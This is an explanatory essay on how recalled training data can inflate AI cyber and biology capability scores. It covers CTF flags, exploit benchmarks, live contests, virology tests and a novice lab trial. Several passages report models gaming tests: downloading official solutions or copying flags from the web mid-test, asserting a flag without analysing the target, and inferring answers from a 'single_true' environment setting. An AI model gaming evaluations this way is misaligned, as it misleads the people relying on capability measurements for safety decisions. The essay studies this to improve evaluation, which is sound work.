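The attack that Astra recalled belongs in the first row. It would be of some use against a machine whose owner had not installed the repair, but of little use against an up-to-date one. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". He adds that it is lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A model could lower those barriers by recalling known attacks, even if it could not find any new flaws.

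To measure what a model can do with new flaws, evaluators need targets that it cannot have read about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about contamination, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code on these targets far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the tests it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

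OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It took 29 hours to successfully attack a browser build that lacked some protections, but only another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has published. OpenAI's decision to give Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful 100%.

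### The cost of each error

An evaluator who mistakes real skill for recall will underestimate the risk, and the developer may then relax safeguards that the model needs. An evaluator who misses recall raises a false alarm, at least where the threat involves a new target. False alarms can be harmful too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend software. But a company can lift an unnecessary restriction later, and it can't undo a serious attack.

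Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and an auditor estimates the probability that the model recalled each solution. Suppose also that these estimates are accurate and that the threat involves new flaws, so only solutions the model reasoned out should count.

| Auditor's probability of recall | Solutions | Expected to be recalled | Expected to be reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
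| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The evaluator excludes every solution with a probability above 0.5 of being recalled. This threshold is right for a leaderboard, where wrongly excluding a solution is about as bad as wrongly counting one. It leads to nine expected errors (six reasoned solutions excluded and three recalled ones counted), while counting all 50 solutions would lead to 17.

Now suppose the score will determine which safeguards the model gets, and overlooking a reasoned solution is nine times as costly as counting a recalled one. Excluding the 20 doubtful solutions has an expected cost of 6 × 9 + 3 = 57. Counting everything costs 17, so the same threshold is now wrong. If overlooking a reasoned solution is c times as costly, the evaluator should exclude a solution only when

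probability of recall > c / (c + 1)

This gives 0.5 for the leaderboard and 0.9 for the safety decision, and no solution in the example reaches 0.9.

The difference could change whether this model gets stronger safeguards. If they apply to any model that can solve 32 tasks by reasoning, the leaderboard's score of 30 would leave this model without them, although the expected number solved by reasoning is 33. If the threat is the exploitation of known flaws in unpatched software, the evaluator should count all 50 solutions and doesn't need the auditor.

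### Flags and published solutions

Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges like those in Cybench, where the solver has to find a secret string, called a flag. Flags suit forensic checks because they are very hard to guess. A flag of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values. Real flags are often readable phrases with some letters replaced by numbers, which makes them less random but still hard to guess. A model that gives the right flag without having examined the target has almost certainly seen it somewhere.

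Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, asked models for flags after showing them only the challenge descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. The published percentages fit a set of 27 challenges, so this was probably two flags. It also gave at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9% of the challenges. These partial matches are much weaker evidence of recall, because a flag may contain an ordinary word that the description suggests. On NYU-CTF, a harder collection, no model gave an exact flag.

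A model can benefit from a published solution by remembering either the flag or the method. After a contest, players post write-ups explaining how they solved the challenges. A model that remembers the method from a write-up can carry out the attack and get the flag from the target, so getting the flag shows that the attack worked but not that the model devised it. Some benchmarks generate a new flag for every run, which prevents a model from succeeding with a memorized flag but not with a memorized method.

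*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of 1,056 flags that six recent models had recovered from older challenges. In 72.9% of cases, the model had carried out an attack. In 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that it had worked out the flag in its reasoning. There was no evidence of either in the other 16.2%. In most of these (151 cases), the flag was visible in the test environment, and only 17 involved recall or lookup. In one of those 17, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and gave the flag anyway.

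These counts may understate recall, because a run in which the model followed a remembered write-up would count as an attack. Milner and colleagues also calculated stricter scores that credit only observed attacks. These scores were 17.4% to 22.6% lower for every model and changed the models' ranking. But they also excluded the flags that models had correctly worked out in their reasoning, and excluding those would be a serious mistake in a safety decision.

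It is unclear how much write-ups raise scores. *AICrypto* (2025), a set of cryptography tests, has 85 challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. Models tended to do worse on the challenges with official solutions, which is evidence against a large effect. However, organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, and players may have posted their own solutions to the other 65.

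Agents can also look up a write-up during the test, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. In an example from *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a program, recognized it as a task from a 2023 contest, and downloaded the official solution.

### Live competitions

A contest that is still running has no published write-ups. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) presents a system that enters AI agents in such contests without disrupting the competition. All the agents share one team account, but each sees only its own progress, so it can't learn from another agent's success. The system forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest and checks later ones itself, so the public scoreboard shows a single team.

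Lee and colleagues entered three models in five contests in 2025, using two different agent programs. The models solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. Either contamination or a difference in difficulty could explain the gap. The contests had broadly similar difficulty ratings on a public website, but Lee and colleagues call these ratings a coarse measure and say they cannot separate the two explanations.

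They also told two of the models not to use any knowledge of the old challenges from their training, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that many of the original successes came from contamination. But a model may not be able to ignore what it remembers, and the instruction could also have made it use less legitimate knowledge. Web search had a larger effect, raising one agent's success rate on the old challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from the web.

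The models in this experiment are now old, and their low live scores are little evidence of how current models would perform. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that recent agents would rank in the upper half of a live leaderboard.

Some models were already doing well in easier contests in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven events that Claude entered. In picoCTF, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams, about 3,900 of which solved nothing. In a Hack The Box contest, it solved 19 of 20. It solved none in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifying round, two of the hardest contests. The challenges were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training. The picoCTF result is especially useful because Claude Opus 4.7 could recite old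 flags from that contest, and a model evidently didn't need to remember them to do well there.

Live contests are less convenient than a fixed benchmark because an evaluator can't repeat one under the same conditions, and the next contest may be harder. The result also depends on how people run the model. For part of picoCTF, an Anthropic researcher passed information to Claude by hand, and progress was slowest then.

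### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

The dispute over recall also bears on the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found.

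Several of the benchmarks, such as Cybench and ExploitBench, use old contests or known flaws, so recall could have raised the index. But recall would put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend only if it helped that model more than earlier ones. That is possible, since larger models memorize more. Some of the other tests are harder to memorize, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, which an agent has to attack in many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the same institute, reports a significant improvement on them.

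Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. After Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Recall can't explain the discovery of previously unknown flaws. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

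The benchmarks give models comparable tasks but are open to recall. Recall can't explain the real discoveries, but the effect of spending on them is unclear. A fair comparison would give an older and a newer model the same budget to search for flaws in the same up-to-date software. Mythos Preview's lead is now partly a historical question, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the cyber performance of Mythos 5, which is modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

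### Contamination in biology tests

Biology tests seldom have anything like a flag, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of recall. These tests also account for much of the evidence on biological risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

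The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most common dangerous-capability evaluations. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, often with an image. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed it, left out material it considered too hazardous and wanted to test knowledge that people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks. Answers of this kind are less likely to be in a model's training data by chance. But TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's statement that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Any of these labs could train on the questions by accident, as the makers of Soofi S did with GPQA.

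SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.8% on VCT and 57.7% on a second version of the test. If the second version consisted of new questions of the same difficulty, the similar scores would be good evidence that recall had not raised the first score. But we can't conclude this without knowing how the two versions differ.

OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes between published and unpublished material. The table gives Astra's scores on three of its tests. OpenAI also reports what each score would be if every refusal counted as a success, because the model may refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

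| Test | Material | Score | With refusals as successes | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Published protocols with added errors | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Protocols not available online | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Unpublished questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

Astra fell short of the expert threshold on the published protocols and exceeded it on the unpublished ones. If contamination had strongly inflated its scores, we would expect the reverse. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and different scientists set the thresholds. In the third test, whether Astra passes the threshold depends on how refusals are treated, so that choice matters more than a small amount of recall would.

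For its highest level of biological risk, OpenAI has added three tests based on unpublished experimental data. In one, the model has to predict how mutations change the activity of SHP2, a human protein. OpenAI gives the model about half of the measurements and has it predict the other half. Because scientists have studied SHP2 for years, OpenAI keeps the well-known mutations out of the half to predict. Astra's best score was 0.40, below a provisional threshold of 0.60.

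Models can still find clues to the answers when test data is private. In an older OpenAI test based on private data, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

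Some biology tests are meant to measure recall. World-Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's score as 68%. That score reflects knowledge the model could share with a user if it learned the facts from the scientific literature, but if it learned the answers from a leaked copy of the test, it might know little beyond those questions.

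Anthropic draws a related distinction in its risk thresholds. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons, for which recalled knowledge can be a large part of the danger. Anthropic uses VCT as a test for this threshold. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, for which existing instructions are not enough. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

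Recall matters most to the second judgment, because a model that does well on familiar problems may still be unable to replace an expert on a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more evaluations that involve people.

### A trial with novices

The most direct way to measure how much AI models help people is to see what people can do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

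Recall of test answers can't inflate this result, because the novices had to do the work themselves and a memorized answer key wouldn't have helped them. If the model recalled a protocol that helped them finish a task, that help would count. So the trial measures the model's help regardless of its source, which is what people who want to count recall are asking for.

The trial doesn't show why the models made so little difference. The novices may have asked the wrong questions, or lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. Even without contamination, high scores on biology questions could therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

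The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. If the novices were divided evenly and about half of one group completed a task, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The models tested are now more than a year old, so a developer can't use the trial to dismiss a warning from a test of a current model. The trial also didn't involve experts, whose work Anthropic's higher threshold covers.
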